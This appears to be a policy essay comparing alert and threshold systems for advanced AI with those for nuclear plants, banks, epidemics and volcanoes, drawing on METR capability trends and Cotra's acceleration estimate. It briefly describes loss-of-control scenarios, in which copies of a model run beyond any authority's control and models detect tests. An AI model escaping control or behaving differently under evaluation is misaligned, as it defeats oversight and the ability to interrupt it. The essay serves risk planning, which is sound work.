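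How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts loss-of-control scenarios by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. If a company can shut down a misbehaving agent in its own data centre, officials can work out further details afterwards, but once copies are running on machines that nobody in authority controls, the best opportunity to act has probably passed. Prescribed responses to persistent harms therefore have to start early, on weaker evidence.

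Some preparations are useful even when nobody knows the final remedy. British authorities can check a weak bank's deposit records long before they decide whether to close it. Mehta suggests that AI developers write plans for safely interrupting or retiring their models, like the "living wills" banks write to explain how they could close in an orderly way. Writing such a plan would reveal which other systems depend on the model.

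### Faster than committees

METR tracks AI progress by a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the time horizon on METR's mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. The table shows how much it would grow at that rate over intervals used in banking and in Anthropic's policy.

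| Interval | What takes that long | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | The wait between an American bank's capital reports, or the shortest between Anthropic's risk reports | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | The longest wait between Anthropic's risk reports | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | The notice that banks may get of a higher countercyclical buffer | 10 times |
| 2 years | British supervisors' new cycle of periodic meetings | About 100 times |

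Models that can complete longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous, and they remain weaker at the judgment that research also requires. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

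On the other hand, some thresholds may respond late. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must speed up researchers' work in order to double overall progress. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the redacted evidence. The estimate has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computation. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
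2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If these matter equally and only the work speeds up, it must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten times.

The figure would be lower if AI caused only part of the acceleration. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but METR (2026) warned in May that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. If Cotra's reasoning is even roughly right, AI can speed up researchers several times over before progress doubles. A threshold set at doubled progress, like Anthropic's, then lags behind research automation unless the company acts on a forecast.

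Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. Davidson considers a runaway acceleration far from inevitable.

Other alert systems deal with dangers that develop faster than AI does. NORAD's officers and nuclear plant staff can decide within minutes because someone on duty has the authority to act and a procedure to follow. Rapid AI progress is therefore a reason not to rely on quarterly meetings, but it isn't a reason to reject alert levels. Mehta would set the basic requirements from trends over weeks or quarters, and tighten them immediately after a single dangerous test result.

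Rapid AI progress is a more serious problem when nobody has agreed on a response, because officials will have to devise one while capabilities keep growing. AI thresholds also go out of date faster. The nuclear industry went 12 years between the last two editions of its guidance on action levels, whereas Anthropic rewrote its research threshold twice in under five months.

### Which precedents fit best

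Whether a danger is man-made or natural is a poor guide to how well its alert system would work as a model for AI. Outbreaks are natural, yet WHO learns of them from governments that may lose by reporting them, much as an AI regulator would depend on developers. The capital buffer responds to human behaviour, but officials set it using public statistics that go back decades, and no similar statistics exist for AI. Four other features are a better guide to which systems suit AI.

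| Danger | Inspection | Measurement | History | Can people stop it at the source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident | Inspectors at every plant | Instruments with well-understood readings | Very few serious accidents | Often, by restoring cooling |
| Bank failure | Examiners with legal access | Detailed accounts that can mislead | Hundreds of failures | Usually, by restricting or closing the bank |
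| Epidemic | Depends on the affected government | Poor at first, then better | Many outbreaks | Sometimes, if they find it early |
| Eruption | Open to scientists | Good instruments, uncertain meaning | Hundreds of eruptions | No |
| Advanced AI | Mostly by the developer's consent | Tests that models may detect | Some incidents, no catastrophe | Probably, until copies spread |

Volcano alerts are least useful as a template for warnings about the capabilities of a company's AI. They work on the assumption that scientists can put instruments where they need them, that past eruptions offer some guide, and that nobody can stop the danger, so the main response is to move people away. Governments can, however, order an AI developer to pause. Volcanologists' methods of combining expert estimates could still help where there are few records. If an AI model had already spread beyond its developer's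 control, an epidemic would be the closer comparison, since officials would have to find copies in many countries, and some governments might prefer not to report them.

Nuclear plants are the best model for inspection and for setting thresholds when there have been few past disasters. Banks offer more guidance on measures that companies try to manage, and on acting against a company before it fails. But no precedent solves the problem of measurement. Mehta concedes that critics could call the proposed AI buffers estimates layered on estimates. On this view, the buffers might give false assurance because they copy banking's ratios and tiers without the conditions that make them work. Mehta proposes testing and correcting the measures in pilot exercises before anyone relies on them. Until then, inspection and reporting duties are safer to borrow than numerical thresholds, because these duties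 remain useful even if the numbers turn out to be wrong.
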